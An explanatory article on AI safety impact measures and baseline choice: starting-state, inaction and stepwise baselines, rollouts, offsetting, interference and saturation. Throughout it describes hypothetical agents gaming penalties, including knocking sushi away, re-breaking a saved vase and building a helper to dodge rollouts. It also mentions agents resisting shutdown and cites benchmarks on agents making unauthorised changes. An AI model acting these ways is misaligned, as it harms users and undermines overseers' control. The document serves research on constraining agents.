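# Bounding an AI agent's causal footprint: impact measures against a do-nothing baseline

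## Why limit how much an AI changes instead of specifying what it should value?

An impact measure assigns a number to how much a plan or action changes the world compared with a baseline, usually what would have happened if the agent (the software that chooses and acts) had done nothing. Everything that differs because the agent acted is its causal footprint. AI safety researchers have studied such measures since at least 2015, mostly as a safeguard. The agent loses points in proportion to the change it causes, so plans that change the world drastically no longer score well. Researchers hope that an agent with a small footprint will be safe even if its designers gave it a poor goal, so nobody would first have to write down everything people value.

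The usual illustration is the Sorcerer's Apprentice, best known from Disney's *Fantasia*, in which an apprentice enchants a broom to fill a cauldron and the broom keeps pouring until the workshop floods. In *AI Alignment* (2016), the transcript of a Stanford talk, Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) turns the story into a scoring rule: a robot gets 1 point if the cauldron is full and 0 if it is empty. This rule causes two problems. First, it omits everything else the apprentice cares about, such as keeping the workshop dry and, far more important, keeping bystanders alive. Once the robot can do more than fill the cauldron or leave it empty, the plan that scores best may be terrible for the apprentice. Second, the robot never finishes, because the probability that the cauldron is full never quite reaches 1 and one more bucket always raises the expected score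 a little.

Or suppose the task is to paint all cars pink. One plan uses many painters. Another releases microscopic machines that copy themselves, coat every car, and keep copying after the last car is done. If only the colour of cars counts, the second plan scores as well as the first, or better if it misses fewer cars. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) makes the general point that an objective covering one aspect of a large environment implicitly gives the rest no weight, and an agent optimising it might cause major disruption for even a tiny advantage on the task.

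Armstrong and Levinstein (2015) explain in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* that a list of what an AI should value has to grow with the AI's power. An AI told to filter spam could do so by shutting down the internet, and one told to cure a person's cancer could kill her and destroy every cell in her body. The designer can add a clause against killing people, but a more powerful AI can affect more things, so it also needs a clause against imprisoning them, then others to protect their happiness and their sense of being free. Any omission lets the original problem return. Armstrong and Levinstein propose instead to keep the AI's effect on the world small, so that it makes a few more paperclips or kills a few cancer cells and otherwise disturbs nothing.

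Why expect "change little" to be any easier to pin down than "do nothing bad"? Part of the answer is that it might have a simpler core. What counts as bad depends on a long and untidy inventory of human concerns, while the size of a change looks, at first sight, like something one could measure without the inventory. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, divide an agent's reward into a part for the task and a part for how the agent should treat its environment whatever the task. Designers usually know the task well. The environment part is harder, because it has to cover everything that should stay as it is. But people have already arranged much of their surroundings to suit themselves, so a penalty on large changes can serve as a coarse approximation of it. (The argument loses force wherever the present arrangement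 is a bad one.)

In *Low-impact agency*, a review of the field, Naiff and Goel (2023) add that people agree about impact more than they agree about value. Their example is that Gandhi and Hitler would both have called the invasion of Poland a big event. That is an easy case, and people may agree much less about small changes. Their other argument seems stronger. An agent that takes only low-impact actions needs an accurate measure only for those actions; for larger changes, the measure need only be accurate enough that the agent avoids them. Errors on the side of caution also make the agent less useful, not less safe. By contrast, an error anywhere in a list of human values may affect the agent's best plan.

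An impact measure still requires some human judgement. Victoria Krakovna, a research scientist at DeepMind who has designed several impact measures, described the work on the podcast AXRP as "minimalistic value alignment". She doubts that a measure could be useful without any information about human preferences, but thinks the approach leaves designers with less to specify.

Another advantage of an impact measure is that it can treat the agent as a black box, judging it by its inputs and outputs alone. Scoring a plan requires the plan and a prediction of its results. It doesn't require knowing the agent's goals or interpreting the millions of numbers inside a neural network. In *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026), separate overseers, which may be smaller models or simple rules, score the actions that a stronger agent proposes. The penalty is the distance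 between those scores and the scores for a cautious default such as doing nothing. Not every design treats the agent as a black box, though. Armstrong and Levinstein have the AI estimate its own impact, so the penalty is only as good as the AI's predictions.

### The general formula

Most of this research uses the vocabulary of reinforcement learning, a kind of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect points. A *state* is a full description of the situation at one moment, including where the robot and the vase are and whether the vase is whole. An *action* is something the agent can do at one step, and it leads, perhaps with some randomness, to the next state. A *policy* is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state. The *reward* is the number of points the agent receives at a step. Researchers call this setup a Markov decision process, where "Markov"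 means that the next state depends only on the current state and action.

The *null action*, or no-op, stands for doing nothing. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) defines it as an action with the same effect as switching the agent off for that step.

Armstrong and Levinstein write the general form of the proposal as

U = u − μR

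Here u is the active goal, such as filtering spam, expressed as a utility, which scores a whole outcome rather than one step. R is the penalty, which grows with the difference between the world with the AI and the world without it. (Elsewhere in the field, R often means reward.) The weight μ (mu) sets how many points of u the agent must gain to make up for one unit of impact. The agent tries to maximize U, which is u minus the weighted penalty. Armstrong and Levinstein also cap u but not R, because otherwise an agent that values paperclips could make enough of them to outweigh any amount of damage.

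MIRI's talk applies the idea to the cauldron, so that a full cauldron now scores 1 − Impact and an empty one 0 − Impact. This is the formula above with μ set to 1. The first few buckets raise the probability that the cauldron is full by more than they raise the expected impact. The hundredth barely changes that probability and wets the floor, so the robot scores higher by stopping if the impact term counts a wet floor.

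Krakovna and colleagues charge the penalty at every step instead of once for the whole outcome. Their agent receives

r(sₜ, aₜ) − β · d(sₜ₊₁; s′ₜ₊₁)

where r is the task reward for taking action aₜ in state sₜ, and d is the deviation, the distance between the state that results, sₜ₊₁, and the corresponding baseline state, s′ₜ₊₁. The weight β does the work of μ. Lindner and colleagues call it λ, as do Overman and Bayati, whose 2026 system still has the same shape of utility minus weighted deviation.

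### Broken vases and broken eggs

Two examples from Krakovna and colleagues show what the penalty is supposed to prevent. In one, an agent has to get from A to B as quickly as possible, and a vase stands on the shortest path. In the other, an agent has to make an omelette. Without the penalty, both agents will break something that can't be put back together. The first agent could avoid this by taking slightly longer to walk around the vase, but the second has to break eggs to make an omelette.

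A side effect is a change the agent causes that its task did not require. If a robot knocks over and breaks a vase while making an omelette, the broken vase is a side effect. Breaking the eggs doesn't count, because the omelette required it.

Some invented numbers show how the formula separates them. Suppose that reaching B earns 10 points, each step subtracts 1, and the direct path takes 4 steps while the detour takes 6. Without a penalty, the agent scores 6 by going through the vase and 4 by going around it, so it breaks the vase. If the weighted penalty for a broken vase is 3, the direct path scores only 3 and the agent takes the detour. Now suppose an omelette earns 20 points and needs three eggs, with the same 3-point penalty for each broken egg. The agent still gains 11 points by making it. The formula has no concept of necessity and only weighs rewards against penalties, so the result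 depends on the weight μ, which is difficult to choose. If μ is halved, the direct path scores 4.5 against the detour's 4, and the agent breaks the vase again.

The definition doesn't mention harm either. Amodei and colleagues note that an agent needn't avoid a side effect that everyone likes. But they expect side effects to be bad on average, because the state of things before the agent arrived may already reflect what people want, and a disturbance is more likely to spoil such a state than to improve it. They also argue that penalizing the agent for breaking vases isn't enough, because a designer can't think of every other kind of damage it might do, such as shorting a socket or damaging a wall.

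Lindner and colleagues restrict the term "side effect" to effects that would remain even if the agent had found the best possible policy for its reward, so clumsiness doesn't count. The agent that walks through the vase has learned its task perfectly well, and more training on the same reward will only make it break the vase more reliably.

Today's AI agents can also cause unintended damage while carrying out a task. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's published rules for how its models should behave, gives the example of a user who asks an assistant to "clean up my desktop" and finds all the files deleted. It addresses the problem with written guidance rather than a formula, telling the assistant to ask when the user's intention is unclear and to take extra care with steps that are hard to reverse. *VeriHarm-Bench* (2026) introduces the term "harmful success" for runs in which a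 coding agent completes a benign task but also deletes unrelated files, corrupts data or weakens access controls. The user may not notice the damage because the task was completed. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 language models on 201 email, calendar and ticket tasks. Agents made changes the user had not authorised in 15.2% of all runs and in 12.8% of the runs that met the user's goal, though the latter rate was only 4.1% for tasks with unambiguous instructions. The benchmark compares an agent's changes with a list of permitted ones, not with a world in which the agent did nothing. Its results are good evidence that the problem exists, but they don't show whether an impact penalty would fix it.

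### Penalty, limit or alarm

Instead of trading impact against reward, a designer can set a hard limit on impact, along the lines of the "budget" that Amodei and colleagues suggest. No reward, however large, would then justify exceeding the limit. But a strict limit can rule out useful tasks. Krakovna and colleagues consider a rule that the agent must never make its starting state unreachable, which would prevent it from making an omelette because it couldn't break the eggs. If the limit is loosened to allow three broken eggs, an agent crossing a room may be able to break a vase without exceeding it, because a limit alone gives the agent no reason to reduce impact that is already below it. A designer can also combine the two approaches by penalising every change and capping the total impact.

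The measure can also serve as an alarm. Software predicts the effects of a proposed plan, sorts them by size and sends the large ones to human operators, who decide whether the plan goes ahead. The measure doesn't have to distinguish good large effects (such as fewer people dying of cancer) from bad ones, because the operators can do that. But it must not miss any large effects, and the operators must understand the ones they are shown. An alarm therefore works better for an AI that proposes a plan and waits for approval than for one that takes a thousand small steps an hour.

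### What every proposal has to supply

All of these uses require a number for the agent's impact. Naiff and Goel divide the problem of calculating it into three parts: a baseline, a measure of difference and a world model.

A simple proposal from MIRI's talk has all of them in one line. Let the AI describe the world by a long list of variables x₁, x₂ and so on. For each variable, predict its value if the agent takes action a and its value if the agent takes the null action, written Ø. Then add up the distances:

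Σᵢ ‖xᵢᵃ − xᵢᴼ̸‖

The baseline is the world that would result if the agent took the null action. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) notes that work on side effects uses the baseline to measure impact and constrain behaviour, not to judge how well an agent performs. For the pink cars, the natural baseline is a world in which people go on buying, crashing and scrapping cars in the old colours. Other baselines, such as the world exactly as it was when the agent started, lead to quite different behaviour.

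The deviation measure is the formula for how different the two worlds are, here a plain sum of distances. It determines whether a billion repainted doors count for more or less than one poisoned river. A plain sum counts every variable, whether or not anyone cares about it, but Naiff and Goel argue that a meaningful measure has to depend on the changes that matter to people.

The world model predicts what will happen with the action and without it. If it doesn't predict that the painting machines will keep copying themselves, the penalty for releasing them will be too small to stop the plan, however well the designers chose everything else. Krakovna and colleagues could leave the world model out of their scheme, which has a baseline and a deviation measure, because they worked with toy environments of a few squares with simple, fixed rules. An agent in the real world has to rely on an imperfect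 model that changes as the agent learns, so an action that counted as small last month may not count as small today. Naiff and Goel consider this problem as important as the other two and, as of 2023, knew of little research on it.

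## What exactly counts as doing nothing?

An impact penalty compares the actual world with one in which the agent did nothing, but "did nothing" is ambiguous. It could mean that the agent did nothing from the moment its designers finished building it, from the beginning of a task, or only during the latest step. Researchers have worked mainly with four baselines. Each one after the first fixes a fault in an earlier one but has so far introduced a new fault.

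### The starting state

The simplest baseline is the state of the world when the agent began work, so s′ₜ = s₀ at every step t in the penalty formula. This requires only a record of that state, not a guess about what would have happened without the agent. Krakovna and colleagues point out that some older methods for safe exploration (letting an agent learn by trial and error without wrecking its surroundings) already use this baseline. In those methods, the agent learns an extra policy for returning the environment roughly to its starting state.

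This works well when only the agent changes the world. If people or natural processes also change it, the world drifts away from s₀ whatever the agent does, and the agent is penalized for the drift. The agent can therefore reduce its penalty by preventing those changes, which is called *interference*.

Krakovna and colleagues built a test for interference called Sushi, a gridworld (a toy environment in which the agent moves one square at a time) that represents a conveyor-belt restaurant. After each of the agent's actions, the belt carries a dish of sushi one square to the right, and a hungry human eats the sushi if it reaches the end. The agent earns its reward for reaching a goal square, which takes the same number of steps whether or not it walks onto the belt and knocks the sushi off. An agent rewarded only for reaching the goal therefore has no reason to touch the dish. But once the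 human has eaten the sushi, the agent can no longer reach any state with sushi in it, so an agent penalized for such losses relative to the starting state s₀ does better by knocking the sushi off the belt before the human can eat it.

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, give interference an exact definition. Set the task reward to zero, so that the agent receives only the part of its reward that is supposed to discourage side effects. Let π′ be the baseline policy, for example always choosing the no-op, and let W_π(s₀) be the discounted total that a policy π collects from the initial state. An interference incentive exists if there is some policy π_int with

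W_{π_int}(s₀) > W_{π′}(s₀)

An agent without a task should not be able to score higher by acting than by doing nothing. If it can, the safety term itself is causing the activity. The starting-state baseline fails this test in Sushi, because an agent with no task would still score higher by removing the dish.

### A world in which nobody switched the AI on

Armstrong and Levinstein compare the actual world with one in which the AI never started. The human eats the sushi in both worlds, so the AI no longer receives a penalty for it.

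A running AI already has evidence that it was turned on, though, so it needs a way to estimate what the world would be like if it hadn't been. Armstrong and Levinstein propose sending the AI's start signal along a wire through a noisy environment, such as an unstable gas, which has a tiny chance of blocking it. They write X for the event that the signal gets through and the AI turns on, and ¬X ("not X") for the event that it doesn't. The penalty then compares the probabilities the AI assigns to various future worlds given X with those it assigns given ¬X.

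The odd device prevents a division by zero. The probability of an outcome A given ¬X is the probability of A and ¬X together, divided by the probability of ¬X, which would be zero if the AI were certain to start. Any chance of failure above zero is enough, however small, because the conditional probability doesn't depend on how likely ¬X is. So the designers can make X almost certain and still use the AI they built.

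But ¬X isn't quite a world without the AI. Armstrong and Levinstein admit in a footnote that people whose AI failed to start would probably suspect a fault and try again. The comparison world might then contain the same AI, started ten minutes later, and almost anything the AI went on to do would look like a small difference. They suggest ways to handle this but leave the details to other work. They also worry that people will behave differently just because they can see that the AI is on, so they propose sealing it in a box that keeps outsiders from telling X from ¬X until the AI does something. The box is meant to ensure that any visible difference comes from the AI's decisions, not to restrain it.

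### No-ops for the whole episode

Later experiments replaced the faulty wire with the no-op. The *inaction baseline*, written sₜ⁽⁰⁾, is the state the world would have reached by step t if the agent had chosen the no-op at every step since the start of the episode (one run of the task). This was more convenient because a program can simulate a string of no-ops more easily than a history in which nobody deployed the agent. The meaning changes slightly, because the agent is now present but idle, and an agent's mere presence can influence its environment, as Lindner and colleagues note. For example, a robot standing motionless in a doorway still blocks the door.

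Like Armstrong and Levinstein's version, the inaction baseline removes the reason to interfere in Sushi, but it causes trouble once the agent has succeeded at something. Krakovna and colleagues demonstrate this in Vase, another conveyor belt gridworld, where the belt carries a vase that breaks if it reaches the end. The agent earns its reward for taking the vase off the belt, and the designer wants it to leave the vase alone after that. In the baseline, where the agent never moves, the vase breaks, so an intact vase counts as a deviation and the agent keeps being penalized for it after collecting the reward. The agent can end the penalty by *offsetting*, which here means putting the vase back on the belt and letting it break.

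Some invented numbers make the incentive plain. Suppose that saving the vase earns 50 points, once, and that the difference between a whole vase and a broken one then costs 0.1 points at each of the 20 steps that remain. An agent that leaves the vase alone ends up with 50 − 20 × 0.1 = 48.0 points. An agent that returns it to the belt straight away ends up with 50, because its world soon matches the baseline again. Breaking the vase saves 2.0 points. (In practice it saves slightly less, as the agent still pays during the step or two before the vase falls.)

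A larger reward for saving the vase wouldn't help, because the agent keeps the reward even if it then breaks the vase. A heavier penalty makes matters worse. At twice the weight, breaking the vase saves the agent 4.0 points. In the earlier example, where the vase was on the shortest path, raising the weight protected it instead.

The same reasoning applies when the baseline is the world in which nobody switched the AI on. If the AI cures a patient who would have died in that world, her survival keeps adding to the penalty. More generally, Naiff and Goel describe how an agent that has already taken a high-impact action, perhaps because the reward outweighed the penalty at the time, has a reason to reverse as much of the impact as possible, regardless of the harm this does.

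### A no-op in place of the latest action

The *stepwise inaction baseline* keeps the agent's history up to step t − 1 and compares the current state with the one that would have followed if the agent had then chosen the no-op. Krakovna and colleagues write this counterfactual state as sₜ⁽ᵗ⁻¹⁾. Lindner and colleagues credit the baseline to Alexander Turner, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Prasad Tadepalli.

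With the same vase and the same numbers, the agent receives a penalty of 0.1 when it lifts the vase off the belt, because its world then differs from the baseline. At the next step, the comparison starts from a world in which the vase is already safe. Staying put matches the baseline, so if the agent does that from then on, it receives no further penalty and its total is 49.9. Returning the vase to the belt would be a new departure from doing nothing, and the penalty of at least another 0.1 would bring the total down to 49.8 or less. The agent receives a penalty for each change only once, when it makes the change, so there is no continuing penalty that it could stop by undoing its work.

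*Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) still uses this baseline because it penalizes an action's effects only once and does not penalize inaction.

Rewinding only one step can miss delayed effects. Suppose the agent puts a vase *onto* a belt. One step later the vase is still whole, as it would have been if the agent had done nothing, so the two worlds hardly differ. Two steps after that, the vase breaks. But by then the baseline starts from a world in which the vase is already rolling towards the end of the belt, so doing nothing also leads to a broken vase. The agent is never penalized for the breakage, and for the same reason it could drop a vase from the top of a tower without penalty.

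*Inaction rollouts* fix this. At each step, a model of the environment predicts two futures in which the agent does nothing further, the first starting from the state its action produced and the second from the baseline state. The penalty is based on the difference between these futures instead of the difference between the present states. If the agent has just put the vase on the belt, the vase breaks in the first future and stays whole in the second, so the penalty applies as soon as the agent acts.

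Turner and colleagues compare the futures at a single later step, which is simple to compute but misses anything that happens afterwards. Krakovna and colleagues compare them at every later step and give distant steps less weight. For the simplest deviation measure they test, the penalty becomes

(1 − γ) · Σₖ γᵏ · d(sₜ₊ₖ; s′ₜ₊ₖ)

where k counts the steps into the predicted future, starting from 0, the states are those in the two rollouts, and γ (gamma) is a discount factor between 0 and 1. The factor 1 − γ makes the weights add up to 1. Suppose that d is 0 while the vase is whole and 1 once it has broken. A vase that breaks after two steps then costs γ². That is 0.81 if γ is 0.9, so the agent pays most of the price in advance. A vase that breaks after fifty steps costs only about 0.005 with the same γ, or about 0.6 if γ is 0.99. So the discount factor also decides how patient a saboteur would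 have to be.

A rollout requires only a prediction of what follows the no-op in each state, not a simulation of everything the agent might do. But it assumes that the agent will do nothing afterwards, which a clever agent might exploit by first building a helper to act in its place.

### What the gridworld experiments found

Krakovna and colleagues tested the starting state, the inaction baseline and the stepwise baseline with rollouts. They combined each with several deviation measures. Unreachability measures how hard it is to get back to the baseline state, relative reachability averages the loss in reachability across all states, and attainable utility tracks how well the agent could pursue other goals. Some versions used discounting, which treats a state as less reachable if it takes longer to reach, and others counted only whether the agent could reach it at all. For relative reachability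 and attainable utility, they also varied whether the measure counted every change or only losses.

The agent learned by Q-learning, a standard method in which it keeps a table of how good each action is in each state. It explored less and less over 9,000 episodes, then followed what it had learned for another 1,000. Each environment had a performance score, hidden from the agent, that reflected what the designer really wanted, scaled so that 1 meant the desired behaviour and 0 the undesired one. The researchers tried eight penalty weights from 0.1 to 300, kept whichever gave the best score over the last 100 episodes, and averaged over 20 runs with different random seeds.

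| Baseline | Sushi (interference) | Vase (offsetting) |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty at all | 0.8 | 0.98 |
| Starting state | 0 with relative reachability and attainable utility | Good with every measure |
| Inaction | Near 1 with every measure | 0 with discounted unreachability and discounted relative reachability |
| Stepwise inaction, with rollouts | Near 1 with every measure | Good with every measure |

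Each penalty's score comes from the best of eight weights, so a score of 0 means that none of the eight scored higher. The good scores are generous, because a designer outside the laboratory has no hidden score to use when choosing a weight. The agent also had a perfect model of what the no-op would do.

A few of the good results in Sushi and Vase were accidental. In Sushi, unreachability with the starting-state baseline produced no interference only because the agent could never return to the starting state, so the penalty stayed at its maximum and did not affect the agent's choices. In Vase, the inaction baseline produced no offsetting when the measure was undiscounted and counted only losses. Taking a vase off the belt is reversible, so such a measure does not penalize it and the agent has nothing to offset. Offsetting returned when the measure counted every change. Discounted, losses-only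 attainable utility avoided offsetting some of the time, which Krakovna and colleagues attributed to the learning process not having settled.

As the row without a penalty shows, an unpenalized agent did fairly well in both environments, and adding a penalty with the wrong baseline reduced its score to 0. Sushi and Vase therefore show which penalties make an agent do worse, but other tests, such as the Box gridworld, are needed to show whether a penalty prevents any damage. In the Box gridworld, the outcome depends on the choice of deviation measure.

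Krakovna and colleagues (2020) repeated the Sushi test with a different safety term, which rewards the agent for staying able to carry out possible future tasks. Without a baseline, the agent interfered with the sushi once per episode. When they filtered out future tasks that would have become impossible even if the agent had done nothing since the start, interference fell to 0. When a small neural network estimated the safety term instead of an exact calculation, the filter reduced interference from 0.64 times per episode to 0.05. They also proved that the filter removes every incentive to interfere if the environment is deterministic, meaning that each action has only one possible result. In these tests, the agent had no perfect model of doing nothing, so it used what it had seen happen after its own no-ops and assumed that nothing would change in states where it had never tried one. This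 worked about as well as an exact model.

### Sometimes the agent should undo what it did

The stepwise baseline with rollouts looks best on these results, and the 2018 paper recommends it. Two years later, Krakovna and a partly different group of colleagues recommended going back to no-ops from the start of the episode because of an example involving a door.

Suppose an agent must open the front door to go to the store, and if it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase inside. When the agent opens the door, the rollout correctly predicts the broken vase, and the agent is penalized. Once the agent is outside, the stepwise baseline is a world in which the door is already open and the agent does nothing, so the vase breaks by default. Leaving the door open adds no further penalty, and closing it doesn't cancel the earlier one, so the agent sets off for the store without closing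 the door. Under the inaction baseline, the comparison is with a house where the door stayed shut and the vase stayed whole. The agent keeps being penalized for the breakage unless it prevents it, so it closes the door.

Krakovna, writing as Vika in *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures* (2020), adds a case in which a car accelerates to reach its destination, and from then on the no-op means continuing at constant speed. The car is approaching a red light where a pedestrian is crossing. The agent was penalized for the predicted collision when it accelerated, and avoiding the collision doesn't reverse that penalty. Running the light is now the default, so braking would probably be penalized as a deviation.

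Braking and closing the door are both forms of offsetting. The one-step rewind that stops an agent from smashing the vase it has just saved also removes its incentive to clean up after itself. Krakovna describes this as a tradeoff between penalising delayed effects and avoiding offsetting. The tradeoff arises because offsetting is bad when it undoes what the task was meant to achieve, such as saving the vase, but desirable when it undoes something that was only a means to the goal, such as opening the door to get to the store.

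Krakovna mainly proposes going back to the inaction baseline, letting the agent offset freely, and using the task reward to protect the results of the task. The agent might earn 1 point for every step at which the vase is whole, instead of a single reward for lifting it off the belt. With the earlier penalty, breaking the vase would then avoid a penalty of 0.1 per step but lose 1 point of reward per step, so the agent leaves it alone. The task reward has to cover more under this proposal, but Krakovna considers that reasonable because specifying what the agent should achieve is already the designers' job.

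Lindner and colleagues raise three objections to using a reward for the finished state to prevent offsetting. A reward large enough to prevent offsetting may also be large enough to make the agent ignore harmful side effects of that state. Many tasks have no finished state, only rewards along the way. And an agent that keeps receiving rewards after the job is done has a new reason to stop people from switching it off. The last objection seems to me the most serious for a safety measure, since resisting shutdown is one of the things low impact is supposed to prevent.

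If designers can't write such a reward, Krakovna suggests restarting the inaction baseline each time the agent receives a task reward. In Vase, the baseline restarts once the agent has saved the vase, so the intact vase no longer counts as a deviation. On the trip to the store, the reward comes only at the end, so the open door counts as a deviation until the agent closes it. The method works only if rewards are rare and mark real achievements. If the agent receives a reward at every step, the method becomes the stepwise baseline.

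Lindner and colleagues instead use a causal graph, a diagram of which events cause which others, to decide what the agent may undo. The agent should leave alone anything downstream of the goal, since that is a consequence of the task, but it may undo anything else. This matches the intuition about the door and the vase, but someone has to supply the graph, and they leave open how to extend the idea to tasks without a clear goal state. Naiff and Goel suggest a compromise in which the agent plans for a limited period and compares its plan with doing nothing over that period. It then has a reason to shut doors it opened a minute ago but none to reverse what it did last year. Reversing old changes is more dangerous because people may have made decisions that depend on them. However, effects that appear after the period ends are not penalized.

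One problem remains under all of these baselines. In *Dynamic inconsistency of the inaction and initial state baseline* (2020), Armstrong imagines a robot that is rewarded for reaching a blue button and penalized whenever its ability to reach a red one increases or decreases, as it would be under attainable utility preservation. Walking to the blue button changes its distance from the red one, so it is penalized along the way. Now suppose the robot can, without losing any reward, block itself from heading to the red button for a while. It is penalized once for the lost ability and can then walk anywhere without further penalty. The robot gives up an option it would never have used, only to reduce its total penalty. Armstrong (2020), in *Why is the impact penalty time-inconsistent?*, attributes the problem to penalties that depend on what the agent could achieve with its best policy, not to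 resetting the baseline at each step. A fix would therefore have to change the deviation measure.

### When doing nothing is dangerous

All the no-op baselines depend on an idle agent being harmless. That is true of a cleaning robot, but an agent that does nothing while driving a car on a highway will probably crash.

A dangerous baseline is a bad example for the agent to follow, and it also weakens the penalty. Krakovna and colleagues describe a car on a winding road, where at any moment doing nothing would send the car off the road. The agent then gets no penalty for spilling coffee in the car, or for any other damage that the crash would have caused anyway.

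Starting the no-ops at the beginning of the episode helps if the car starts in a garage, but not if the agent takes over from a human driver at full speed, as Lindner and colleagues point out. They see a related problem in rollouts, which assume that the agent does nothing after its current action. If the agent is considering a jump, the rollout leaves out the landing, so the impact measure penalizes the agent for a fall it would have prevented. They suggest predicting the future with a more sensible policy, such as the one the agent is following.

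This stems from a disagreement about what a baseline is for. Lindner and colleagues think it should represent a safe policy. Krakovna and colleagues wrote in 2020 that it should represent what happens by default, whether or not that is good, so that the agent is penalized only for what it causes. In the discussion under her post, Krakovna gives the example of someone who dies while an AI sits undeployed, and she doesn't count the death as part of the AI's impact. The two views give the same answer for a robot that starts out switched off in a cupboard. They differ once people depend on the agent to keep doing something, and then the default view is hard to defend, because we wouldn't excuse a human driver who merely stopped steering.

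The usual reply is to replace the no-op with a safer default. For the winding road, Krakovna and colleagues suggest following the road, though they admit this policy is hard to define without reference to the task. Lindner and colleagues consider policies designed by experts, which take time to write and aren't always feasible. Turner, commenting on Krakovna's post, proposes training a "dumber" policy to represent what would normally happen and measuring the agent's actions against it. The default could also be to hand over to a person. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* describes a reference value, proposed by Kosoy in 2021, based on an agent that always delegates to the human. Kosoy's proposal concerns performance, but an impact measure could use the same default wherever a human can take over in time.

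The most detailed recent version comes from Chen (2026), in *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents*, which treats an AI agent as something to insure. Every action with outside consequences has a "safe default", the least committing action that still serves the same intention. Instead of sending an email, the agent saves a draft. Instead of paying an invoice, it prepares the payment for approval, and instead of deleting a database table it logs the proposed change. The agent then pays a toll:

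toll = risk of loss if it acts − risk of loss if it takes the safe default

Both terms are calculated as if the agent follows the same fixed policy afterwards, which doesn't have to be a series of no-ops. A contract fixes the defaults in advance, because an operator who chose them after seeing the toll would pick the ones that made it smallest.

For office software this seems a clear improvement on the no-op, since a saved draft is both safe and close to what the user wanted. But somebody has to specify a default for every kind of action and, because the toll measures expected loss instead of change, define what counts as a loss. That gives up part of the appeal of impact measures. Chen's paper is theoretical and reports no experiments.

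### When every action looks enormous

Even with a safe default, an impact penalty can create what Lindner and colleagues call the inaction incentive. In many real environments, tiny disturbances grow into large ones. A robot that crosses a street moves some air, for example, and weeks later the weather differs in detail from what it would have been. If the penalty measures the difference between this world and the one where the robot stood still, it will be huge for crossing the street and for nearly everything else the robot could do.

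Adjusting the penalty weight may not fix this. The agent never moves if the weight is high, and a weight low enough to let it cross the street may be too low to stop it from doing real damage, because the measure doesn't distinguish that damage from the accidental change in the weather. Lindner and colleagues add that the agent can still work if only unusual actions, such as firing a weapon, set off the chaos, because it can avoid them. It can't do its job if ordinary movement sets off the chaos too.

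Better predictions make the problem worse. The agent is penalized only for effects it foresees, and a very good model foresees all of the change in the weather, which a crude model would miss. Using a worse model is hardly a solution, since an agent needs good predictions to avoid side effects at all. Switching between the inaction and stepwise baselines doesn't help either, because in a chaotic world a single different action can make the two futures diverge.

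## If every act disturbs everything after it, how can impact be measured at all?

The weather is only the most familiar example of how every physical act slightly alters everything it can reach. Physicists call the region an act can reach its future *light cone*. It contains every place and time that a signal from the act could get to at the speed of light or slower. One second after a robot moves its arm, the light cone includes everything within 300,000 kilometres, and after about eight minutes it includes the Sun. The act can't affect anything outside the cone, so the cone sets an upper limit on the agent's causal footprint, but the footprint seems to fill the whole cone.

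In *Low impact*, an entry in the online encyclopedia Arbital, Yudkowsky points out that twitching a thumb, or even firing a single neuron, moves some atoms. This shifts their gravitational pull, which eventually exerts an infinitesimal force on atoms on the other side of the galaxy. Even a computer that only thinks has such effects, because its transistors move electrons when they switch. Armstrong and Levinstein call this the fundamental challenge for low impact. A world in which the AI starts must differ physically from one in which it doesn't, and the differences compound with time.

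### Counting the things that change

The most obvious measure counts the variables that an action affects and charges the agent for each one. But if every action affects all N variables in its light cone, every action costs μN. The difference between the scores of two plans, a and b, is then

(u(a) − μN) − (u(b) − μN) = u(a) − u(b)

In a failure called *saturation*, every action receives the same maximal impact score. The penalty then cancels out, and the agent prefers whichever plan it would have preferred without a penalty.

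The null action might avoid the maximal penalty, since it has no impact compared with itself. But all other actions would still receive the same penalty, so changing its weight can't make the agent choose a safer plan that earns fewer points. Suppose painting all cars pink earns 10 points with human painters and 10.1 with the self-copying machines. If the weighted penalty is 6, the plans score 4 and 4.1, so the agent releases the machines. If it is 12, both plans score below 0, so the agent does nothing.

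Designers might not notice this during training, because the agent calculates its impact from its own model of the world. An early model may contain only a few hundred variables, with arrows showing which affect which. If the painters affect 40 of them and the machines affect 300, the penalty visibly works. Once the agent learns more physics, its model has arrows from every action to every particle in the light cone, so the two plans receive the same score. Yudkowsky warns that such an AI would be safe in training and unsafe later, perhaps only once it was too intelligent for anyone to shut down.

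Naiff and Goel state the general requirement that an agent's judgements of impact should continue to match people's as its model improves. They note that people's judgements can also change as their beliefs change. Someone who loses their religion may stop thinking private blasphemy is momentous. But that person still has other reasons to think some acts matter more than others, whereas an agent with a saturated count has none.

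### Adding up how far everything moves

Measuring the size of each change should help, since the thumb hardly moves those distant atoms. Yudkowsky considers adding up how far every atom is expected to move from where it would have been if the agent had done nothing. More generally, the penalty is proportional to

E[‖(o | π₀) − (o | πₖ)‖]

where π₀ is the policy of doing nothing, πₖ is the policy the agent is considering, and o is the outcome. The bars stand for the distance between the two outcomes, and E for the average over everything the agent is unsure about.

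Measured this way, moving a thumb has almost no impact. But a measure defined over atoms would return 0 as soon as the AI decided that the world contains only quarks. The distance would have to carry over from one model of the world to another, so that designers could watch it work on chess moves or blocks in a simulated room and then rely on it when the AI models the world as quantum fields. Yudkowsky assumes for the sake of argument that such a distance exists, but remarks that this already sounds far from simple.

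Even then, the chaotic growth of small disturbances can saturate the measure. Suppose an action displaces some air by 10⁻¹⁰ metres, about the width of an atom, and the displacement doubles every two days. Growing to 1,000 kilometres, or 10⁶ metres, is an increase by a factor of 10¹⁶, which takes about 53 doublings, or 106 days. Within four months, storms are in different places than they would otherwise have been.

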